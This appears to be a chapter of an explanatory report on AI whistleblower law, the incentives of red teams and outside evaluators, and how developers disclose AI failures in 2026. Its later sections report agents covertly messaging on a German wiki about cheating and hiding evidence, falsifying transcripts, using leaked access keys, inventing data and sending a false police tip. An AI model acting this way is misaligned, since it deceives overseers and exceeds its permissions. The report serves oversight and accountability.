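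The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven AI developers in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025, partly on their whistleblowing policies and reporting culture. None received an overall grade above C+. At the time, OpenAI was the only one of the seven that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and it did so after the reports about its non-disparagement terms.

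These ratings are better evidence about policies than about culture. Outsiders can read a published policy and count public scandals, but they cannot survey a company's engineers about what happened to the last person who raised a concern. The index's most useful measure may be whether a policy is public, because employees can hold a company to a policy it has published.

### What the law protects

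A company can change its own policies, and it usually decides whether it has broken them. Laws give employees rights they can enforce in court. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in Congress in May 2025, but it has not become law.

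| Rule | Whom it protects | Whom they can tell | Does it cover a failure that broke no law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A superior, a colleague with authority to investigate, the state attorney general or a federal authority | Only if it points to a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
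| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, former employees and job applicants, among others | The employer or a public authority, and the public in limited cases | Usually not |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors | A supervisor, a regulator or Congress | Yes, if the company fails to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger |

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model evading its developer's control. An engineer who sees one harmless login would struggle to show reasonable cause to believe in a danger on this scale. She also may not count as a protected employee if her job is to improve the model's performance and someone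 else is responsible for safety.

But SB 53 also protects reports that a developer has violated the law itself, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If her company's framework promises to monitor models during tests and the company has stopped doing so, she can report a violation even though nothing has gone wrong yet. Her protection therefore depends partly on how much her employer has publicly promised, and staff at a company with a vague framework have less to report.

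The law also bans contracts that prevent protected employees from making these disclosures, so a California developer could not use terms like OpenAI's 2024 terms against them. Large developers must offer these employees an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. For these employees, the updates partly make up for the lack of a deadline in OpenAI's policy.

In the EU, more kinds of worker are protected, but their reports must concern a breach. The EU's whistleblower directive also counts acts that defeat the purpose of the rules as breaches, which may help in doubtful cases, and mistaken employees stay protected if they had reasonable grounds for their report. A harmless login would usually fall outside the directive. If the AI Act required the company to assess and reduce that kind of risk and the company ignored the login, reporting its inaction could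 qualify. According to OpenAI's policy, EU employees may also go public if, for example, an authority failed to act in time or they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger.

The proposed federal act comes closest to what the 2024 letter asked for. It would protect people who report a company's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company broke no law. It would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let others steal advanced AI technology. But it too sets a threshold of danger, and an employee who has seen one odd log may not know whether that is enough to meet it. Early reports are the most useful to a developer, but because the evidence of danger is still thin, they are also the hardest to fit under any of these laws.

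None of the three clearly protects someone who takes a concern privately to an outside evaluator. If Korbak lost his job only because of how he talked to METR, SB 53 would probably not help him, since METR is not a public authority. He would have a stronger case if he could show that OpenAI was really punishing him for warning his superiors about a catastrophic risk.

In a case like that, SB 53 could also force the company to explain the dismissal. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A phrase like "breach of trust" would not be enough. But a lawsuit can take years, and in the meantime her former colleagues would have to decide what to report without knowing why she was dismissed.

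## How terms of work affect what red teams and outside evaluators report

Red teams and outside evaluators are supposed to find failures, so they have less reason than an ordinary engineer to keep quiet about one. They can still soften a finding, test only what the client asked about, or leave a result out of the published version. Whether they do probably depends on the terms of their work. The most important terms are who chooses and pays them, who sets the scope and length of their testing, who decides what they may publish, whether they can expect to be invited back, and whether a finding can delay a launch.

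Arrangements vary, but the typical terms differ between four groups of testers.

| Tester | Who chooses and pays | Who controls publication | What an unwelcome finding can cost the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff red team | The developer | The developer | Standing with colleagues, promotion or the job |
| Contractor | The developer, or a firm it hires | Usually the developer, through a confidentiality agreement | The next contract |
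| Outside evaluator | The developer invites the evaluator and may pay nothing | Both sides negotiate it | Access to the next model |
| Unpaid researcher | Nobody | The researcher | A suspended account or a lawsuit |

### Who chooses and pays the tester

The strongest causal evidence comes from factories in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of the state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting plants there must submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

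The system had formal safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, when a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors probably never took the measurements.

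The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings on unannounced visits, called back-checks.
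- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants that were under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of those plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the back-checks found that 59 percent did. Auditors had placed 73 percent of the plants between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent in the back-checks. A reading just under the limit presumably attracts less attention than an implausibly clean one.

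The following approximate figures, calculated from the study's estimates, cover all the pollutants.

| | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New rules | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new rules therefore reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, and the dirtiest plants had reduced theirs the most. Plants had good reason to worry about an accurate report, because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one in ten in the year before the study.

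Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. Comparing each firm's reports under the two sets of rules gave a similar result for reported pollution levels, so the new rules changed how firms behaved and did not simply attract more honest ones. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors reported 39 percent of plants as just under the limit for particles, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

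The experiment introduced the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce one another, and the earlier calculation shows how. An auditor reports honestly if R < V + dC. Suppose an honest report of high pollution costs the auditor 5 in lost business and 1 in measuring, so R is 6. V is 0, and the penalty if someone discovers a false report (C) is 20.

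| Rules | R | Chance of discovery (d) | dC | Does the auditor report honestly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 6 | 1% | 0.2 | No |
| Back-checks only | 6 | 20% | 4 | No |
| Random assignment and central payment only | 1 | 1% | 0.2 | No |
| All of these | 1 | 20% | 4 | Yes |

Auditors whose work is back-checked still have a reason to please the client if the client chooses and pays them. Random assignment and central payment remove that reason, but without back-checks, auditors are paid whatever they report, so the easiest thing is to skip the measuring and make up a number.

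### From factories to AI models

AI developers also tend to choose their own testers. Because there are few frontier developers, losing one as a client can hurt a tester more than losing one factory would hurt an auditor in Gujarat. The experiment gives good reason to expect that this makes reports more lenient, but it is much weaker evidence of how large the effect is. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

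Pollution has a legal limit and a standard way of measuring it, but the results of an AI test depend heavily on the tester's skill and persistence. If a second team finds a failure that the first team's report doesn't mention, the first team may have hidden it or missed it.

A client or regulator could get around this by planting a known fault. In the invented case, the developer could train a copy of the model to use any password it finds, give it to the testers without telling them about the change, and see whether the behavior appears in their report. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which someone randomly changes what an inspector is inspecting and checks whether the inspector reports the change. Omitting a planted fault from the report would still not prove dishonesty, but a tester who omitted many of them would be unreliable whether or not they were dishonest.

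Random assignment would also be harder for AI. In the first year of the experiment, 42 auditing firms were working in the two regions. Far fewer organizations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and a developer would have to share confidential information with whichever one it was assigned. The plants cleaned up because a regulator with enforcement powers read the audits. When a tester reports only to the developer, an accurate report has no effect unless the developer chooses to act on it.

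AI evaluators may differ most from the Gujarat auditors in how their reports mislead. The auditors invented numbers, and there is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators do. AI evaluators are more likely to mislead by honestly answering a narrow question, which no back-check would catch.

### Who sets the scope and the time

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how much evaluators' reports depend on the scope of their work. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their terms of work in unusual detail. Two of them worked for METR, and the third, from Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for their analysis.

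OpenAI defined the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13, although nearly all the records the evaluators saw dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI and the evaluators agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, and how they behaved. Six were close to questions METR had already published as a guide for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehavior. The question was reasonable, since many of the test's tasks turned out to be impossible, but the answer could also shift some of the blame away from the company.

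The evaluators did not examine three questions from METR's guide: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the models would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behavior had arisen in training. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. Wijk and colleagues could therefore be completely candid about the models without telling readers whether staff should have stopped the tests in June.

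The time available also affected what the evaluators found. OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit, from the evening of July 29 to July 31. In their first draft, the evaluators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they had received the broadest data late on the final day. OpenAI invited them back on August 5 and 6. By the end of that visit they had about 285 transcripts, but their analysis suggested these covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the analysis with a larger sample and put the share at roughly 30 percent.

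OpenAI invited them back again on August 15 and 16 and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. They now had a little over 90 percent of the models' activity on the main message board. They learned only on this third visit that models had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, in about 7 percent of those examined. A report based on the two days originally planned would have been honest but missed one of the investigation's most important findings.

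Other testers have complained about having too little time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4, an earlier model, told the newspaper that testers had discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. A tester who has a few days can miss such capabilities even if she reports everything she finds.

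### Who decides what to publish

OpenAI's agreement with the evaluators let the company remove any non-public information from their report. The evaluators kept the right to give a general description of the scope and terms of their work. They stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts from the models' written reasoning. OpenAI cited intellectual property and allowed only 30 in the public version, and the evaluators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and the evaluators changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places. The statement at the top helps readers judge the deletions but not the changes of emphasis.

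Critics said these terms gave OpenAI too much control. In a September 9 letter to OpenAI's chief executive, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms of the audit, allowed access to data from only one week and limited other access. He asked whether OpenAI had refused any of the evaluators' requests. He also pointed out that other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts by AI agents on an abandoned German website. Blumenthal has proposed a bill that would require independent audits.

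The evaluators' own account supports only part of this criticism. OpenAI told them it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator control of Artifactory, OpenAI's internal software service, that day, and July 13 because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those dates make sense for studying the attack, but they exclude whatever else the models were doing before and after it.

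On August 3 the evaluators asked OpenAI for much broader data, but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying that the data would take substantial time to assemble. Less than two weeks later, it supplied most of what they wanted. OpenAI seems more likely to have been adjusting its plans during a crisis than to have been determined to hide the attack, although the evaluators' work still did not cover the excluded questions.

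Others have defended the arrangement as better than the alternative. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* notes that OpenAI gave outside researchers access voluntarily and was not required to publish so much detail. In a post with the same title as the report, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that OpenAI's cooperation set an "excellent precedent" for investigating similar incidents.

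The public learned far more from the investigation than it would have from OpenAI alone, and the investigation is good evidence about the models' behavior during the week it covered. But it was not an audit of OpenAI. The evaluators did not see the company's own report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

### The next invitation

An evaluator that takes no money can still depend on the developer for access. Let A be the value of access to the next model, p the chance of another invitation after a gentle report, and q the chance after a harsh one. The expected cost of being harsh is then

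(p − q) × A

If A is 20, p is 0.9 and q is 0.6, the cost is 6. This can affect the evaluator even if the developer threatens no one, as long as the evaluator believes that q is lower than p. Assigning evaluators at random would make p and q equal, as it nearly did for auditors in Gujarat.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge a pressure of this kind in a footnote. They write that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. These considerations affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they say they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

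Few testers write so frankly about their own work. The evaluators worried that nobody independent would investigate the next incident, which is a good reason to want an invitation, so the footnote shows that the pressure can exist without greed. But readers can't tell which passages would have been more critical without that worry.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. The evaluators in the investigation spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact in October, which may make employees more guarded in such conversations, even if METR keeps its access.

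Beyond this footnote, there is little direct evidence on how candid AI testers are. *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, by Inie, Stray and Derczynski, draws on interviews with people who attack language models, but it covers their motives and methods, not what they leave out of their reports. No published study appears to have compared AI testers' reports with an independent measurement of the same thing, as Duflo and colleagues did for pollution. The claim that AI testers soften their findings therefore rests mainly on their incentives and on evidence from other industries.

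### Whether a finding delays a launch

Unlike outside evaluators, members of a staff red team don't need to be invited back, but they have to work with the people whose launch they delay. A company can make this easier by deciding in advance which results will stop a model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company added an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. Like OpenAI's new rule on severe alerts, a fixed threshold spares the tester from arguing for a delay.

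On September 28, 2026, OpenAI showed that test results could stop a release. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal article (Zeff, 2026), reported that the company had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

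Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with a task without asking permission. It also sometimes turned to outside tools that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision to shelve the model after the Journal's story.

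OpenAI had acted on test results before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August the company expanded its testing and paused some internal work over Astra's hacking abilities. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes trial testimony that the safety committee of OpenAI's board had formally asked for delays twice and met no pushback. The committee's requests for more information had delayed other models too. The testimony didn't specify when or why the committee had asked for the delays.

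The GPT-6.1 decision is good evidence that findings reached people with the authority to act, and that those people put the findings ahead of a launch date. Months earlier, executives had told two worried employees that testing had to keep to the schedule. A red-teamer who watched the company shelve a finished model has reason to put a higher value (V) on reporting.

The findings were also unusually easy to act on. The model had done worse than its predecessor, so the testers could cite that comparison instead of arguing from one odd log. OpenAI was under heavy outside pressure after a summer of incidents, and it expected its next models to be more capable, so giving this one up was a smaller loss. It is impossible to know how many other findings failed to stop a release, because a company has little reason to publicize those.

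Three days later, however, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees gave staff a very different signal about discussing findings with outsiders.

### Researchers without an invitation

Unpaid researchers have no client and can publish what they like. They revealed the posts on the German website, which the investigators with access to OpenAI's offices had no mandate to look for. But these researchers can study only released models and the public traces of a failure, and a developer can cut off their accounts or sue them.

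*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that developers' terms of service deter useful research. Rules against misuse often forbid what safety researchers have to do, such as deliberately getting a model to produce harmful material. Some developers have access programs for researchers, but these let the company choose who evaluates its models, as the plants in Gujarat chose their auditors.

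Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbor, a developer promises not to sue researchers who work in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it also promises not to suspend their accounts. The second promise matters because a suspension can end a project without any lawsuit. Both promises lower the penalty for reporting (R) in the earlier calculation.

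The main difficulty is that a researcher and an attacker may type the same requests. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, or that developers could offer a fair appeal after a suspension. Vouching favors people at recognized institutions, and an appeal comes only after the work has stopped.

A researcher also needs somewhere to send a finding. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for coordinated flaw disclosure, in which the finder tells the affected companies first and gives them time to fix the problem before publishing. It proposes a standard report form, and disclosure programs that accept many kinds of flaw and protect the people who report them. A trick that works on one company's model often works on others, so the paper also proposes a shared center that would make reporting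 less futile by passing each report to every developer who could fix the flaw.

Developers have since adopted parts of these proposals. In 2024 Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for reporting a general way around its models' safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI offered up to $25,000 for a single method of defeating its safeguards on biology, but required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement that barred them from telling anyone else about the flaws they found.

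The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a safe harbor. Companies that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, commit not to retaliate by legal or technical means against independent evaluators for testing their models or publishing the results. To be protected, evaluators must meet conditions such as following the company's disclosure policy and not deliberately accessing users' confidential data. The commitment covers models on the market, so it would not have helped anyone investigate the internal research model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

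## What AI developers tell the public and regulators

Failures inside an AI developer usually become public only if the company announces them. Its executives worry about regulators, courts, investors, customers and journalists much as an engineer reporting a failure worries about her manager.

### When silence counts as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that companies will voluntarily disclose even bad news. Suppose a developer has tested how safely its model behaves and given it a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. Customers pay according to the score they expect. The developer can keep its score secret but cannot lie about it.

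If every developer kept quiet, customers would assume each had the average score of 50. Any developer above 50 would then gain by publishing its score. Customers would now assume that a silent developer had scored between 0 and 50, or 25 on average, so developers above 25 would publish too. This would continue until only a developer with a score of 0 had nothing to gain by publishing.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument fails when outsiders cannot tell whether a company has anything to disclose. A silent developer may be hiding a bad score, but it may also never have run the test. Let p be the probability that it has a score, and t the score below which it keeps quiet. A developer that scores exactly t gains nothing either way, so t must equal the score that customers expect from a silent developer:

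t = [(1 − p) × 50 + p × (t/100) × (t/2)] / [(1 − p) + p × (t/100)]

Silent developers without a score average 50, and those hiding one average t/2. Solving for t gives

t = 100 × √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

| Chance that the developer has a score (p) | It keeps quiet about scores below |
|---|---|
| 50% | 41 |
| 90% | 24 |
| 99% | 9 |
| 100% | 0 |

Even when customers are 90 percent sure that the developer has a score, it can profitably hide nearly the worst quarter of results.

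AI failures resemble Dye's case more than Grossman's and Milgrom's. Customers know that a new car has been through a crash test, but they do not know whether a model misbehaved during training, or whether anyone noticed. A developer that publicizes how thoroughly it monitors its models makes its silence more suspicious, because outsiders can assume it would have seen a failure. If a developer monitors little, or says little about its monitoring, outsiders can more easily believe that it is silent because it saw nothing.

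Both arguments assume that outsiders are suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in laboratory experiments and found that people were not suspicious enough, so participants with bad information gained by withholding it. The arguments also leave out that publishing a failure can help attackers, reveal trade secrets or provide evidence for a lawsuit.

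### What happened when a hospital admitted its errors

Hospitals feared lawsuits too, and the University of Michigan's health system tested whether that fear was justified. In 2001 it began telling patients about medical errors, investigating those errors, and offering compensation when poor care had caused an injury. It still defended care it considered reasonable.

*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) used records from 1995 to 2007 to compare the years before and after the program was fully running.

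| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Total liability costs also fell by about 59 percent. Admitting errors clearly did not set off the wave of lawsuits that hospital lawyers feared.

The figures are weaker evidence that candor caused the improvement. The study had no comparison hospitals, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. The program combined admitting mistakes with compensation and safety improvements, so the study cannot separate their effects. The health system also employed its doctors and owned its insurer, which made it easier to agree to admit a mistake. One of the researchers, Richard Boothman, ran the program.

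A later study, *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018), compared four Massachusetts hospitals that had similar programs with hospitals that had none. Trends in new claims and legal defense costs improved at some of the four, most other outcomes did not change significantly, and liability trends did not worsen at any of them. Candor therefore looks safe for hospitals, but the savings at Michigan may have been unusually large.

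AI developers have less reason than hospitals to think that admitting a failure is safe. An injured patient often knows that something went wrong and may sue to find out what it was, so an honest explanation can remove a reason for suing. The victim of an AI failure may not know about it, so a developer's admission can prompt a complaint that no one would otherwise have made. Hospitals can also admit an error to one family in private, while a developer that publishes a failure reveals it to competitors, customers and prosecutors.

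### The messages on a German wiki

OpenAI faced this choice in the summer of 2026. In May, its agents began writing on DseWiki, a website for German-speaking programmers that anyone could edit. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Published counts of the agents' posts range from 15,000 to nearly 20,000.

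The agents used the site as a message board, and other agents used OpenAI's internal software service the same way. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, describes messages about cheating on tasks, getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding the evidence. When the site's moderator started deleting pages in June, the agents made backup copies.

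OpenAI learned of this weeks before September, according to two people who spoke to Reuters, but kept it secret while executives dealt with the attack on Hugging Face. In its August 26 blog post on that attack, OpenAI acknowledged that agents had in rare cases found unauthorized ways to communicate during training, and gave a hypothetical example of messages hidden in web addresses.

In late August, two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the wiki while searching the internet for signs of unauthorized AI activity. About half of the agents had given themselves names that suggested a link to OpenAI. Public server logs showed that much of the activity came from cloud servers of a kind OpenAI sometimes uses, and that OpenAI employees later visited the site repeatedly.

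On September 4, Reuters cited four people who said that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* that unnamed employees also told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet.

OpenAI called the claim that its legal team had discouraged investigation "false". That denial does not settle whether executives told staff to keep quiet, or why the company itself kept quiet. The allegations rest on anonymous sources, but several people supported the account of resistance, and the visits in the server logs are consistent with OpenAI having known about the site.

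The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had taken over "wiki sites", in the plural, according to The Star's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). OpenAI said it had treated the episode as misalignment, similar to cases it had already shared, and the Hugging Face attack as a security incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that the distinction is real, because the attack had security consequences for another company, while the wiki incident looked to OpenAI like a research finding.

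But the wiki also belonged to someone else, and its moderator had to clean up after the agents. The researchers found attempts to tamper with the site itself. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London considered this attempted hacking, which OpenAI disputed. If Olejnik is right, the wiki was a security incident too, though a much smaller one.

Stan (2026) argues in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that OpenAI publishes categories of risk but withholds specific instances. The August blog post fits this criticism. Readers could learn from it that agents sometimes find hidden ways to communicate, but it did not give them enough detail to find the wiki, count the posts or ask the moderator what happened. General descriptions still help other developers test for the same behavior, but outsiders cannot check them.

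Until September, outsiders also had little reason to think there was an instance to disclose, which is the situation in Dye's model. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. Silence is more revealing after a direct question, because a company that knows of no similar cases can simply say so. But it is not conclusive evidence, since lawyers often advise companies under investigation to answer as few questions as possible.

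### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On September 16, OpenAI published its promised rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee may flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams then review it and place it on one of three tracks.

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within 6 business days |
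| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer |

OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but security or legal obligations can delay the details. The company says it favors disclosure when it is unsure how significant a case is. If reviewers decide against making a case public, an employee who disagrees can appeal to senior leadership.

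These rules make disclosure easier for staff because an employee who flags a case is following a procedure instead of accusing colleagues of a cover-up, and someone must decide what to do by a deadline. The framework should lower the penalty for reporting (R) and raise its value (V) in the earlier calculation.

The framework might have helped less with the wiki incident, which happened on another organization's website and could easily have gone on the slowest track. An appeal would then have gone to the senior leaders who, according to Reuters' sources, had kept the incident secret. The framework is also voluntary, so OpenAI can change it. An appeal to someone outside the company's management would be a stronger protection, especially for employees who saw what happened to colleagues two weeks later.

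OpenAI released six reports along with the framework. They all concern unreleased research models or training runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *Not solved*:

- An unreleased model in the Astra family wrote unauthorized instructions into the summaries it made of its own work, including instructions to disregard its constraints. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that the model was leaving itself instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data.
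- A model looking for company earnings searched public code for exposed access keys and used one. When it still could not find the figures, it made them up.
- Models uploaded data to public file-hosting services so that they could cite it, without asking the user.
- Models in separate training runs exchanged requests and answers through OpenAI's internal software service.
- Agents shared a workbook through public hosting services, although their instructions were to use only local files.

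None of these cases appears to have seriously hurt anyone, so the reports include the kind of near miss that rarely reaches a public database. They also provide specific instances, with a count in at least one case, which is what Stan found missing.

Not all of the reports were prompt. OpenAI wrote that it observed the behavior "in the last six months", but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025, about eleven months before publication. Both can be true if OpenAI noticed the October incident only later. In that case, faster publication would have done little to shorten most of the delay.

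### Anthropic's police tip

Anthropic had a similar delay with a failure that reached a police department. On October 9, 2026, the company published a report on Claude's unintended actions during tests and internal use, sorted into four groups: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool for reading web pages.

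In the best-known case, the company had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

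Anthropic found a false tip submitted by Claude in its logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police about it on October 7, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Going by these dates, Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of the 81 days that passed before the call to the police. The delays in other cases from 2026 had different causes.

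| Failure | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the affected party learned from the developer | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | From July 10 | July 19, with the link to Hugging Face made on July 20 | By July 21 | July 16 (the attack) and July 21 (OpenAI's role) |
| Posts on the German wiki | From May | Weeks before September 4 | No published date | September 4 |
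| Fourth unauthorized intrusion by a Claude model | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 |
| False police tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 |

In the wiki case, OpenAI knew about the problem and kept quiet, whereas most of the delay in both Anthropic cases came from slow detection. A company can shorten detection delays by searching its logs more often, but a stricter publication deadline would not shorten them.

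Speed can also make disclosures less accurate. On July 30, Anthropic published an account of three intrusions by Claude models. It described the intrusions as closer to operational failures and suggested that the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, concluding that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs. It blamed the limits of its first analysis on its wish to disclose quickly, which had also led it to use the faster search that missed the fourth intrusion.

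The July account was still worth publishing, because readers learned of three real intrusions six weeks earlier than they otherwise would have. A developer can reduce the risk of error by announcing early what a model did and to whom, and waiting to explain why. OpenAI's initial notices could work this way. But if journalists treat every correction as proof of dishonesty, companies will prefer to wait until the investigation is finished.

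Anthropic has also promised a regular process for publishing such findings, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. Its October report named none of the organizations involved, but the Philadelphia police publicly confirmed that they had received the tip.

### What the law requires

Developers must also report some incidents by law. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show they comply, sets specific deadlines for these reports. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 both apply to developers of the most advanced models.

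| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Deaths, serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The chapter has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since August 2026 |
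| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", which mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophe | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in an emergency | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same kinds of incident as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |

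None of these rules requires the developer to tell the public about an incident. California exempts the reports from its public records law, although the state must publish an anonymized summary each year starting in 2027. EU regulators must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Confidentiality makes reporting less risky for a company, as it does for pilots who report their own mistakes through a confidential system, but it also means that customers and other developers learn little from the reports.

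On September 7, the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki incident from OpenAI, but would not say when. If the report arrived before September 4, OpenAI had told a regulator about an incident that it was keeping from the public. If it arrived later, the company may have reported only because Reuters had exposed the incident.

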